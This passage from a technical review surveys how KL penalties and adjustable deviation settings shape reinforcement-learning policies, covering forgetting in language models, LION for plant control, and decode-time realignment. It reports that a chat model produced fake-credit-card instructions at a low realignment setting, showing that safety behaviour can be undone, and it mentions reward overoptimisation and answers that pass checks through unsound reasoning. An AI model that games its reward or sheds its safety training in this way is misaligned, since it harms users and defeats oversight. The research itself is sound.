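| GRPO, constant weight of 0.02 | 74.0 | 63.3 |
| Accuracy-dependent weight only | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| Question selection only | 76.3 | 73.3 |
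| Both (EXPO) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

Most of the gain seems to come from question selection, since adding the accuracy-dependent weight to it raised the average by only 0.4 points. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the variable weight's 10-point gain there is three problems. On three of the other five benchmarks, using the variable weight alone lowered the score slightly. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

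The comparison also does not show whether the weight has to vary. EXPO's weight is always below the baseline's, so a constant weight of about 0.015 might have worked equally well, but the paper does not test one. Each batch contains 2,048 replies, so its average accuracy probably changes slowly, and the formula acts more like a schedule that strengthens the penalty as the model improves. The paper also warns that training with no penalty is unstable, but does not include such a run.

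### Forgetting other abilities

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models using reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The reinforcement learning used correctness as the reward and no KL penalty. They then compared the two methods' Pareto fronts of new-task and old-task performance. With reinforcement learning, performance on unrelated tests stayed nearly unchanged as the new skill improved. Fine-tuning reached similar skill only with substantial forgetting.

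They then looked for a measure that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. The best was D(π_ref, π), the KL divergence in the opposite direction to this report's default, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, a quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for the default KL, 80% for total variation and at most 58% for measures of weight change. For the language models, it explained 71%.

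The image experiment resembles the example with two correct answers. A network saw handwritten digits and had to answer with any digit of the same parity, so for an even digit 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Fine-tuning on an arbitrary choice among the correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on the correct labels closest in KL to the original network's output caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In this experiment, then, forgetting depended on which correct policy the network learned, and reinforcement learning did not itself prevent it.

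In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether the penalty prevents forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. The table shows their results for the two largest models in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

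| Model and training task | Fine-tuning: gain | Loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
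| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO produced similar gains and losses with penalty weights of 0.05 and 0, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. In these experiments, the penalty was therefore not the main reason that reinforcement learning caused so little forgetting.

Both groups instead attribute the difference to *on-policy* data, replies that the current model writes during training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training only on the model's own correct replies behaved much like GRPO, while a method that learned from other models' correct and incorrect replies behaved like fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a policy made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one mostly unchanged, while fine-tuning took probability from the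 old one. With a single bell curve representing both, fine-tuning caused slightly less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

The two groups disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting, and Chen and colleagues report that the relationship does not always hold in their experiments. Another of their results suggests that training toward a nearby policy is not enough to keep forgetting low. They fine-tuned models on the correct answers among the initial model's own samples. These answers are distributed like samples from the filtered model, the fully correct policy nearest to the initial model. For a similar gain, the fine-tuned models still forgot much more than those trained with reinforcement learning. Collecting new samples at the start of each pass through the data removed most or all of the difference. The difference may arise because a network trained repeatedly on a fixed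 set of answers overfits them and moves past the filtered model.

### Surviving later fine-tuning

A developer may also care about how a model behaves after someone else trains it further. Sabbaghi and colleagues design a method for this called FRPO. It assumes that later training will move the model by at most ρ nats and maximises the lowest average reward within that distance. For small ρ, this lowest reward is approximately

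J(π) − s√(2ρ)

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards under π. This is the reverse of the gain near the reference derived earlier, since a policy that can improve quickly through small changes can also get worse quickly.

Suppose one policy always scores 0.9, and another scores 1 on 90% of replies and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.9, but the second has a standard deviation of 0.3. With ρ = 0.02, its average could fall to about 0.84, while the first policy's would stay at 0.9. FRPO therefore gives extra weight to low-scoring replies. It also keeps the usual KL penalty for deviating from the original model.

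In one experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using either GRPO or FRPO, and then fine-tuned it on code. Before the code training, the GRPO model and the model with the best FRPO setting both scored 73.0% on a mathematics test. Afterwards, the GRPO model scored 42.3% on the mathematics test and the FRPO model scored 64.5%, while their coding scores were nearly equal.

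Sabbaghi and colleagues also varied the penalty weight in safety training. They considered only deviations small enough to preserve the model's helpfulness score and the randomness of its replies. Within this range, FRPO models that had moved further from the original kept higher safety scores after later fine-tuning. They explain that a strong penalty leaves FRPO too little room to find a policy whose reward is stable. This explanation depends on FRPO's objective, so a smaller penalty may not help ordinary GRPO in the same way.

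During later fine-tuning, by contrast, safety scores fell as models moved away from their safety-trained versions, and helpfulness collapsed at a deviation of around 0.3 nats per token. A developer can therefore have good reason to allow more deviation during safety training than afterwards.

### When to keep the penalty

When a program checks everything that matters about a reply, training without a penalty is a reasonable starting point. But a reply can reach the correct final number through unsound reasoning, and code can pass a few weak tests and still be wrong. When the check can miss such errors, some limit on deviation is still useful, along with human review of replies that pass. With a learned reward, the developer can also correct the reward, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does, but overoptimisation remains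 a risk.

If training uses fresh replies from the current model, removing the penalty may do little harm to performance on other tasks. The Llama exception shows that this depends on the model and the task, so a developer should compare short runs with and without the penalty at points where they reach the same accuracy on the new task. The comparison should test the abilities the developer wants to preserve and, if users will sample several answers, success over many attempts. The case for limiting deviation from the reference policy is stronger when training relies on stored replies or another model's answers.

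Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from fairly short runs on models of at most 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained for two passes through the data, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that the link between KL and forgetting is untested on the largest models. In a long run, a fixed reference may eventually block useful changes. Resetting the reference removes that obstacle, but it also removes any fixed limit on total deviation. Either way, developers still need to measure the total deviation from the original model.

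## Training one policy that the user can adjust

Most of the methods so far fix the penalty weight or deviation budget before the policy is deployed. A user who later wants more or less deviation has to switch to another policy from a sweep or train again. Another approach is to train a single policy with an extra input, the *deviation setting*, which is a number that controls the balance between return and deviation. The user can change it while the policy is running.

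Swazinna and colleagues did this for the simulated plant described in the first section. In their method, LION (Learning in Interactive Offline Environments), the deviation setting λ is the adjustable weight mentioned there. It ranges from 0 (pure imitation) to 1 (pure pursuit of predicted return), so a larger λ allows more deviation. In the Diplomacy experiments, λ was a penalty weight, so a larger λ allowed less.

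### How LION trains the policy

LION first trains a small network to imitate the logged actions. It then trains four models of the plant, which predict the next state and reward after each action. Only six of the plant's 20 state variables are visible, so each model also takes the previous 30 steps as input.

The last step trains the policy inside these models. Each simulated run starts from a logged state and lasts 100 steps, with a randomly drawn λ that stays fixed throughout. At step t, the policy receives the state and λ and chooses an action a_t, while the imitation network gives the action b_t that the old controller would probably have taken. All four models predict the reward, and LION uses the lowest prediction, r_t, together with the next state from the same model. Training adjusts the policy to maximise

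sum over steps t of γᵗ · [λ · r_t − (1 − λ) · (a_t − b_t)²]

Dividing by λ turns this into the penalty form with β = (1 − λ)/λ, so λ = 0.2 corresponds to β = 4 and λ = 0.5 to β = 1. Suppose the predicted reward is −(a − 0.8)² and the old controller would choose 0.2. The best action is 0.2 + 0.6λ, which moves evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 as the user raises λ from 0 to 1.

Taking the lowest of the four predictions makes high values of λ less risky. When Swazinna and colleagues used the average prediction instead, the return fell more steeply near λ = 1 on the data from the mediocre and well-tuned controllers. With a single model, it also began to fall at a lower λ.

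The random draws of λ come from a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.1, so about 64% of them lie within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and only about 19% lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Swazinna and colleagues found that the policy needs most of its training at the two extremes and learns the values in between more easily. When they instead drew λ uniformly on one data set, the policy at λ = 0 no longer matched the old controller's return.

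The squared-distance penalty also leaves a gap at λ = 0. It compares the policy with the imitation network only in states that the simulated runs reach, and some of these never occur in the logs. The policy can agree with the network there and still drift away from the recorded behaviour. LION therefore adds an imitation loss on the logs themselves:

η · sum over logged states s and actions a of [a − π(s, λ = 0)]²

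The researchers set η to 0.1 without tuning it, and changing it made little difference as long as it stayed above zero. A developer can check both η and the beta distribution without interacting with the plant, by testing whether the policy at λ = 0 reproduces the logged actions.

In a small navigation task, the logged controller moved to whichever of two points was closer, while the reward was highest at a third point. As λ rose, the policy first stopped going to the logged destination further from the third point, then gradually shifted the remaining destination to the third point. An intermediate λ can therefore produce behaviour found neither in the logs nor in the policy that maximises reward, such as stopping halfway between a logged destination and the point with the highest reward.

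### Results on the plant data

The main test used 16 data sets. Fifteen came from a bad, a mediocre and a well-tuned controller, each combined with five shares of random actions from 0 to 80%, and the last contains only random actions. Swazinna and colleagues ran each trained policy in the plant simulator at many values of λ. As λ increased, the return usually rose to a single peak and then fell, while the distance from the old controller grew steadily. Both patterns help a user who raises λ gradually.

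With the best λ for each data set, LION matched or beat the best of nine earlier offline methods on 13 of the 16 data sets and came close on the other three. This comparison favours LION, because its best λ was chosen from many values tested in the simulator, while each earlier method had one standard setting. LION's results are therefore what a user could reach with a perfect search over λ.

A developer could instead train a separate policy for each setting. Swazinna and colleagues tried this with MOPO, an earlier method that subtracts a penalty from the reward where its plant model is uncertain. Policies with nearly the same penalty often behaved very differently, because each training run is independent, starts from its own random weights and can reach a different solution. In LION, all settings share one network, whose output usually changes little when λ changes little. Joint training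 is also faster. One LION policy took about 45 minutes to train, so 21 separate policies at that speed would take almost 16 hours.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because MOPO also differs from LION in its penalty and its use of learned action values. Training LION separately at each fixed λ would be a cleaner comparison and would show whether sharing a network lowers the return at any setting.

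### Raising the setting step by step

The cautious operator in the first section raises λ from 0 in steps of 0.05 until the return falls below the previous best or below the old controller's, then goes back to the last λ before the drop. Swazinna and colleagues applied the same rule to MOPO, lowering its penalty in steps of 0.1, and to RvS, which imitates the logged actions that led to a requested return. They requested a higher return from RvS at each step.

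| Data set | LION | MOPO | RvS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad controller, 40% random actions | −102.4 | −107.2 | −158.2 |
| Mediocre controller, no random actions | −70.8 | −87.8 | −86.6 |
| Well-tuned controller, 60% random actions | −58.9 | −72.4 | −61.9 |

LION ended with the highest return each time. MOPO started at a penalty of 2.5 and stopped at 2.4, 2.4 and 2.5, so the rule rejected its first or second reduction every time. The search never came near MOPO's default penalty of 1.0. MOPO's results therefore show how badly a step-by-step search works on an uneven curve, and lower penalties may have given better policies. RvS learned few distinct behaviours to choose from because the returns in the logs varied little.

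The number of live tests depends on where the peak lies. With the stopping points given in the first section, LION needed 21, 6 and 9 tests on these data sets, counting the test at λ = 0.

Equal increases in λ can also change the policy's behaviour by very different amounts. If the predicted reward rises by 0.2 for each unit of the action, the best action exceeds the old controller's by 0.1 · λ/(1 − λ). Raising λ from 0.50 to 0.55 then moves the action by 0.02, but raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 moves it by 0.33. An operator can avoid such jumps without live tests by calculating the distance between the policy and the imitation network on logged states and choosing values of λ that increase this distance evenly.

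### Searching for the setting automatically

An operator who supervises many machines may not have time to adjust each one. *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2023) therefore adds an automatic search for λ, called AutoLION. It compares seven search rules on the 16 data sets from the plant and three from simulated moving robots.

The cautious rule above stops at the first drop in return. Another rule continues until the return falls below the logged policy's, then goes back to the best λ seen so far. An invented example shows the difference.

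| λ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 100 | 104 | 103 | 109 | 115 | 112 | 98 |

The first-drop rule stops after testing λ = 0.10 and keeps 0.05, with a return of 104. The other rule continues past the drop to 103 because that is still above the logged policy's return of 100. It stops after testing λ = 0.30 and keeps 0.20, with a return of 115, but it runs one setting that performs worse than the logged policy.

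AutoLION uses four measures to separate these gains and losses. *Mean behavioural regret* is the average shortfall during the search compared with the policy at λ = 0. In the example it is 0 for the first-drop rule and 0.3 for the second rule, which falls short by 2 in one of seven tests. *Mean optimal regret* is the average shortfall compared with the best λ, which is 12.7 for the first-drop rule and 9.1 for the second. The other two measures are the final return and the best return found within a limited number of tests. With four tests, the second rule would have reached only λ = 0.15.

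The experiments followed the same pattern. Both rules had almost no behavioural regret, but the first-drop rule had the lowest final return of all seven methods. The rule that stops only when the return falls below the logged policy's had a final return close to the best. When the number of tests was limited, this second rule lost much of its advantage. A method that fixes all its test points in advance did best in that setting, and differential evolution, which repeatedly combines good candidates, had the lowest optimal regret. Starting at λ = 1 and working downwards found good settings but had more regret of both kinds than either method.

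Average regret can hide a serious failure. A search with 19 tests that lose nothing and one that loses 40 has a mean behavioural regret of 2. If a single bad run can damage equipment, the worst test matters more than the average. The second rule lets deviation keep growing after the return has peaked, so it suits an operator who cares more about return than familiar behaviour.

### Adjustable policies with learned values

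LION adds up predicted rewards over 100 steps instead of learning long-run action values. This limits it on tasks with distant rewards, because errors in the plant models accumulate. Swazinna and colleagues tried adding the same adjustable input to an existing value-based method, but the policy behaved the same at every λ. They suspect unstable value estimates were the cause.

In *Train Once, Get a Family*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) train a policy to imitate logged actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values. An input controls how strongly the weights depend on value. During later training in the live environment, a second network chooses the input with the highest estimated value for each state, so the user has no direct control over deviation. Across 15 data sets, the approach raised the total score of one base method from 1,147 to 1,250 and of another from 773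 to 959.

*Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) adjusts how cautiously a policy treats uncertain estimates. Its values Q(s, a, δ) are lower bounds that should hold with probability at least 1 − δ, so a smaller δ means more caution. In its simplest form, the bound subtracts a margin proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of times action a appears in the data for state s.

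Suppose action A has an estimated value of 1.0 from 100 records, action B has 1.5 from four records, and the constant of proportionality is 1. With δ = 0.01, the bounds are 0.79 for A and 0.43 for B, so the policy picks A. With δ = 0.5, the bounds are 0.92 and 1.08, so it picks B. The policy avoids rarely recorded actions when δ is small, but δ does not correspond to any particular distance from the old controller.

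Hong and colleagues adjust δ automatically while the policy is running, according to how well the values for each δ agree with the rewards and states that follow. In one test, a program trained on a grid where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction then had to cross a grid where only 15% did. Over ten runs, it became less cautious and switched to a shorter route that was now safe enough. Across 17 Atari games, the best fixed δ chosen offline gave average scores of 56.2, 105.9 and 64.7 on three data sets, and adjusting δ raised them to 59.1, 110.1 and 77.8. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped on the first two data sets. The experiments covered only tasks with a fixed list of actions, so they do not show how the method would handle continuous controls like the plant's.

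A user may instead want to request a level of safety. Lee, Heo and colleagues, in *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy for a whole range of prices λ on safety cost, such as coming too close to an obstacle. The objective is

(reward − λ · cost)/(1 + λ)

so a larger λ means more caution. A separate network estimates the total cost at each λ. For an ideal policy this cost never rises as λ increases, which allows a *binary search*. Suppose the user accepts a cost of 25 and λ can be anything from 0 to 2. If the estimate at λ = 1 is 40, the search continues between 1 and 2. If the estimate at 1.5 is 20, it continues between 1 and 1.5. Ten such steps narrow the range to 0.002, and none of them requires a live test.

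In four simulated tasks, the settings found this way kept the average cost between 63% and 100% of the limit, but on one task the policies were less safe and less efficient than those from earlier methods. Lee and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation and tested it on a real wheeled robot among obstacles and pedestrians. The policy's cost was 3.7, compared with 17.6 to 27.6 for three other methods, and its reward was similar to theirs. In a crowded simulation, its cost was only slightly lower than that of the best alternative (68.4 against 69.8), and its reward was the lowest of the four methods.

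Training is the risky part of this method because it collects data with randomly drawn values of λ, which keeps unsafe policies running even late in training. LION avoids this risk by learning from logged data.

Binary search would also find the λ that meets a deviation budget in LION, because the distance from the old controller grew steadily with λ in the plant experiments. An operator could request an average squared distance of 0.05 and find the matching λ by simulating the policy in the learned models. The result would depend on how well those models predict the states that the new policy visits.

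### Does gradual adjustment keep the risk low?

Swazinna and colleagues argue that deployment with LION can begin with minimal risk, because users start at λ = 0, move in small steps and can return at once to an earlier setting. This protects the user only if harm shows up quickly and returning to the earlier setting undoes it.

Noise in the measured returns can stop the search too early. Suppose each step raises the true return by 1, and each measurement has a standard error of 2. The measured return then falls at the first step 36% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 22 times as many runs at each setting. The rule that compares each setting with the logged policy can also stop too early. Even if the logged policy's return is known exactly, a setting that is truly better by 1 appears worse 31% of the time. By the fifth step, when the true gain is 5, this falls below 1%.

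Noise can also make a dangerous setting look safe. Suppose ten settings each cause a failure in 3% of runs, and the user will accept 1%. If the user tests each one 100 times, there is an 89% chance that at least one passes with no more than one failure. For this reason, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, warn against choosing the most aggressive setting that still looks safe. Searching upwards from a safe setting and stopping at the first failed test is much safer, because the first unsafe setting would pass only 19% of the time.

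Prinster and colleagues use a similar search in their method. The user states an acceptable risk, and the method uses data from a safe policy to limit how many times more likely any action may be under the new policy than under the safe one. The method raises this limit only while every setting tested so far meets the stated risk, after allowing for the limited data. This guarantees that the expected risk stays within the stated level if the method's assumptions hold, including that the environment does not change. The method also requires known action probabilities, so it does not directly fit LION's policies, which give one action per state.

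Delayed harm is harder to deal with. A setting might save energy every day but halve the life of a bearing, and a two-week test would show only the saving. Setting λ back to 0 would then restore the old behaviour but not undo the wear. Delays can also mislead the search for a good setting, as when a drop in return at λ = 0.30 comes from wear that began at 0.25. LION's training has the same limitation as the short test, because its simulated runs end after 100 steps and, with γ = 0.97, a reward at step 100 counts for about 5% as much as one at the start.

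Lowering λ partway through a run may also fail to restore the old controller's behavior. During training, every simulated run starts from a logged state and keeps one λ throughout. In operation, the plant may have reached a state that only the policy at the higher λ would lead to. The imitation network has no logged examples there, so its action may be a poor guess at what the old controller would have done. It would be safer to return the plant to a familiar state first, using a procedure that operators already trust.

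The best λ can also change with the plant. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares cautious and bold policies trained on the same data. In all four comparisons, the cautious policy did better when the task stayed the same and the bold one did better when it changed. An operator may therefore need to search for λ again after the plant changes. However, LION's networks stay fixed after training, so changing λ only selects among behaviours learned for the old plant.

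In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy should use what it observes after deployment and assign some probability to actions missing from the data. That would help it recover from a change, but would also expose users to more unfamiliar behaviour.

A user's objective can change even when the system being controlled stays the same. Weber, Swazinna and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data*, give the policy the objectives as inputs, so a user can rebalance them without retraining. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, leave the original policy unchanged and combine its actions with those of a second policy trained for the new objective. At the best setting tested, this helped in four of 12 combinations of task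 and objective, made no clear difference in five and did harm in three. In nine further combinations, where the data included expert behaviour, every setting tested did harm. In these cases, a user who started with the original policy and took one small step away from it would have stopped there, but only after running a worse policy.

At λ = 0, the policy may also differ from the old behaviour it is meant to reproduce. A network that minimises squared error learns the average logged action. If one operator set a valve to 0.1 and another to 0.7 in the same situation, it learns 0.4, which neither of them used. Random actions in the logs have a similar effect. If a controller chose 0.5 but 40% of its actions were random with an average of 0, the network learns 0.3. Swazinna and colleagues list varied human operators as a possible difficulty but saw no problems with imitation in their experiments.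 In a simulated maze task, however, Hossain and colleagues found that the imitating policy never reached the goal and every combination built on it failed too. An operator should therefore check the policy at λ = 0 on held-out logs, including rare situations such as faults, and then run it live for a while before raising λ.

Swazinna and colleagues tested LION and AutoLION only in simulators, and neither paper reports a study with plant operators. The experiments show that the policy's behaviour usually changes smoothly with λ, but not whether operators would notice a harmful change in time or whether controlling λ would make them trust the policy more.

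## Changing the deviation when actions or answers are sampled

Developers have to build the deviation setting into training to get an adjustable policy like LION. Other methods leave the trained networks unchanged and change how the policy samples each answer or action. For language models, this often needs no new training, because the developer usually has the models from before and after reward training. Combining the two approximates the policies that training with other penalty weights would have produced.

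### Mixing the outputs of two language models

*Decoding-time realignment* (DeRa), a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues, starts from the exponential-tilting formula for π_β, the best policy at penalty weight β. Rearranging that formula gives

exp(r(a)/β) = Z · π_β(a)/π_ref(a)

The best policy at a different penalty weight, β/λ, multiplies each reference probability by exp(λ · r(a)/β), which is the left side above raised to the power λ. Substituting the right side gives

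π_new(a) = π_ref(a) · [π_β(a)/π_ref(a)]^λ / Z′

where Z′ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward no longer appears, so the reference and one trained model are enough. DeRa uses λ as its deviation setting. A value of 0 gives the reference, 1 gives the trained model, and values above 1 go further from the reference than the trained model did. In the three-answer example, the policy at β = 1 has probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Setting λ = 2 turns these into 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, which is the best policy at β = 0.5.

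Nobody can compute Z′ directly for a language model, so DeRa applies the formula to one token at a time. The network gives each token a raw score, or *logit*, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Multiplying powers of probabilities therefore amounts to adding logits:

mixed logit = λ · trained logit + (1 − λ) · reference logit

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1 under the reference and 1 and 3 under the trained model. The second token's probability is then 0.27 under the reference and 0.88 under the trained model. With λ = 0.5, the mixed logits are 1.5 and 2, and the second token's probability is 0.62. With λ = 2, the mixed logits are 0 and 5, and the probability is 0.99.

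Applying the rule token by token does not give exactly the same policy as applying it to whole answers. For example, suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to four two-token answers, A1, A2, B1 and B2. A1 has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and β = 1.

| Probability | Reference | Trained model | Exact, λ = 2 | Per-token rule, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token is A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
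| Second token is 1, after A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Whole answer is A1 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The whole error comes from the first token. The trained model weights A by the average of exp(r/β) over A's two continuations, which is (e + 1)/2 = 1.86, and the per-token rule squares this to get 3.46. The exact policy uses the average of the squares, (e² + 1)/2 = 4.19. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so above λ = 1 the rule gives too little weight to tokens that can lead to both good and bad answers. Between 0 and 1 it gives them slightly too much, so at λ = 0.5 A1 has a probability of 0.359 instead of 0.355.

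In this example the per-token policy is still nearly optimal. It deviates by 0.415 nats, and the minimum for the same reward is 0.414. The rule has in effect produced the policy for λ = 1.87, although λ was set to 2. The errors could be larger over hundreds of tokens, so only a comparison with retrained models can show whether the approximation is good enough.

### Agreement with retrained models

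Liu and colleagues first trained a small model to write summaries within a narrow range of lengths. DeRa and separately trained models received similar rewards at each setting, and their summaries had similar length distributions. A language model rated the summaries from both as worse as the length reward rose.

The main test used summaries of Reddit posts and a model trained with β = 0.1. Settings from λ = 0.5 to λ = 10 approximated penalty weights from 0.2 down to 0.01. A large language model compared the summaries on 1,000 test posts, and DeRa's win rates generally agreed with those of models retrained at each weight. With both methods, win rates improved when λ rose above 1, which indicates that the original penalty was too strong. The methods were also compared on how often a model gives the human-preferred summary of a pair a higher average log-probability per token. On this measure,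 DeRa matched the retrained models at low λ, but the gap widened as λ increased.

DeRa can also help developers choose a stronger penalty. Liu and colleagues tried eleven values of λ from 0 to 2 with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. Conversation scores were near their best at λ = 1 and only slightly lower at 0.5. The researchers then retrained the model at the penalty weight corresponding to λ = 0.5. The retrained model averaged 7.23 out of 10 for conversation, against 7.37 for the original, and kept more of its mathematical ability. A developer who cared about both might prefer it, and finding it took one extra training run instead of a full sweep of penalty weights.

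Using DeRa directly roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate an answer, because both models have to process every token. For a service with many users, it therefore makes more sense to use DeRa to choose a setting and then retrain at that setting. Running both models is easier to justify when different users or tasks need different settings.

Raising λ far enough produces broken text. In one task, a model had to rewrite arguments for and against a policy as ordinary prose without adding any claims. With λ = 0.011 it added its own claims, and with λ = 2 it kept to the arguments given. With λ = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray numbers and formatting marks. One likely cause is that a high λ magnifies small errors in the trained model. For example, a nonsense token might have a probability of 0.001 under the reference and 0.002 under the trained model, while a sensible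 one has 0.5 under both. With λ = 10, their weights before rescaling are 0.001 × 2¹⁰ = 1.02 and 0.5, so the nonsense token becomes about twice as likely as the sensible one.

At the other end of the range, Zephyr-7B generated instructions for making a fake credit card when λ was 0. With λ = 1/6, its output disclaimed support for crime but gave a general overview, and with λ = 1 its output warned against the idea. Low values of λ can restore behaviour that safety training removed, so someone has to decide which values users may choose.

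### Avoiding the cost of a second model

The alternative that needs the least computation is to mix the weights of the two networks, taking λ times each trained weight plus 1 − λ times the matching reference weight. This gives a single network that runs at normal speed. However, a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. If a tiny network outputs the product of two weights, which are both 1 in the reference and both 3 after training, the outputs are 1 and 9. Averaging the outputs gives 5, but averaging the weights gives 2 × 2 = 4. The tilting formula and its per-token version therefore do not apply to mixed weights. Liu and colleagues found that mixing Zephyr-7B's weights worked but gave lower conversation scores than mixing its logits. Serving users at different values of λ also requires a separate set of weights for each value.

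*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways to avoid running two full models. One is to train a copy of the reference to imitate the mixed logits at a chosen λ. The copy runs at normal speed, but its λ is fixed. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their trained model was a version that other developers had improved using 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, and it solved more problems with shorter reasoning. Each imitation run took only 200 steps of 16 examples each. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved and the reduction in tokens compared with the reference.

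| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | – |
| λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 17% |
| Trained model | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 34% |
| λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37% |
| λ = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42% |
| λ = 5 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.0 | 48% |
| λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 51% |
| λ = 2, repeated once | 29.2 | 25.0 | 81.4 | 55% |
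| λ = 2, repeated twice | 14.6 | 15.4 | 75.9 | 60% |

Accuracy peaks slightly beyond the trained model, at λ = 1.5, and then falls while the answers keep getting shorter. Zhu and colleagues say the 55% cut in tokens comes without any loss in performance. That is roughly right compared with the reference. The AIME 2024 score fell from 30.0 to 29.2, a difference of two attempts out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts each), and the other two scores rose. But the version with the 55% cut scored 8 points lower on AIME 2024 than the trained model.

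In the last two rows, the imitating model replaces the trained model and the procedure starts again. If imitation were exact, repeating it once would be equivalent to using λ = 4, and repeating it twice to using λ = 8. But the twice-repeated version did far worse than the single run at λ = 10. A model trained in this way may therefore behave quite differently from what one would expect from its nominal setting, so its deviation needs to be measured, like that of any other trained model.

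Zhu and colleagues' other method keeps λ adjustable. They copy the network's bottom layer and adjust the copy so that it initially passes its input through unchanged. They then insert it below the original layers and train only this added layer. When the model answers, it processes the text both with and without the added layer, and the method mixes the two sets of logits according to λ. This avoids storing a second full model, but the memory that holds intermediate results for earlier tokens still doubles, and the model generates text more slowly.

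The next table compares this method with DeRa by win rate, in percent, on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests on which a language model judges the replies. Full training here means updating all the weights on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

| Model | Reference | Full training | DeRa, λ = 2 | Added layer, λ = 1 | Added layer, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 2.0 | 11.6 | 19.8 | 11.0 | 21.8 |
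| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 | 24.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 2.8 | 15.6 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 8.3 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 50.3 |

Training one added layer came close to full training at λ = 1, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it took 50 minutes instead of about three and a half hours. Raising λ to 2 helped three of the four models under both methods, but with DeRa it hurt the smallest one. Results on a different benchmark are harder to interpret because DeRa has the same two scores for the 3B Llama model and the 1.5B Qwen model, which may be a copying error.

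Arena-Hard scores also don't show a serious side effect of raising λ. When λ rose from 0.5 to 2 in the 7-billion-parameter model with the added layer, the model's score for the opening reply in a conversation rose from 8.17 to 8.51 out of 10, but its score for the follow-up reply fell from 7.53 to 5.58. A user who chose λ by looking only at single replies would not have noticed this decline, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to training data that contained only single exchanges.

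They also used the method to switch between long and short reasoning, with λ = 0 for the original long form and λ = 1 for the short one. Most of the change happened around λ = 0.5, so behaviour again changed unevenly with λ. Setting λ below 0 pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from short reasoning and raised its average accuracy on the three mathematics tests by nearly 4%.

That experiment trained the added layer on example answers rather than a reward, so there was no penalty weight for λ to divide. The formula still applies because any trained model is the best policy for some reward, given by β · log[π(a)/π_ref(a)]. Mixing then traces the front for this implied reward. If training fell short of the ideal curve for the intended reward, changing λ does not correct the shortfall.

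### Guiding a control policy

Many recent controllers that choose a continuous quantity, such as a steering value, start with random noise and turn it into an action over a series of small steps. At each step, a network gives the direction in which to move the unfinished action. A continuous action isn't chosen from a list of tokens, so there are no logits to mix, but averaging two of these directions plays the same role.

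Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, use this idea in a method called CFGRL. They label each recorded action as good if its advantage, the estimated value of the action minus the average for that state, is at least zero. The network learns to reproduce recorded actions from noise given the state and the label. For 10% of the training examples the label is blank, so the same network also learns to imitate all the recorded actions. During sampling, each step follows

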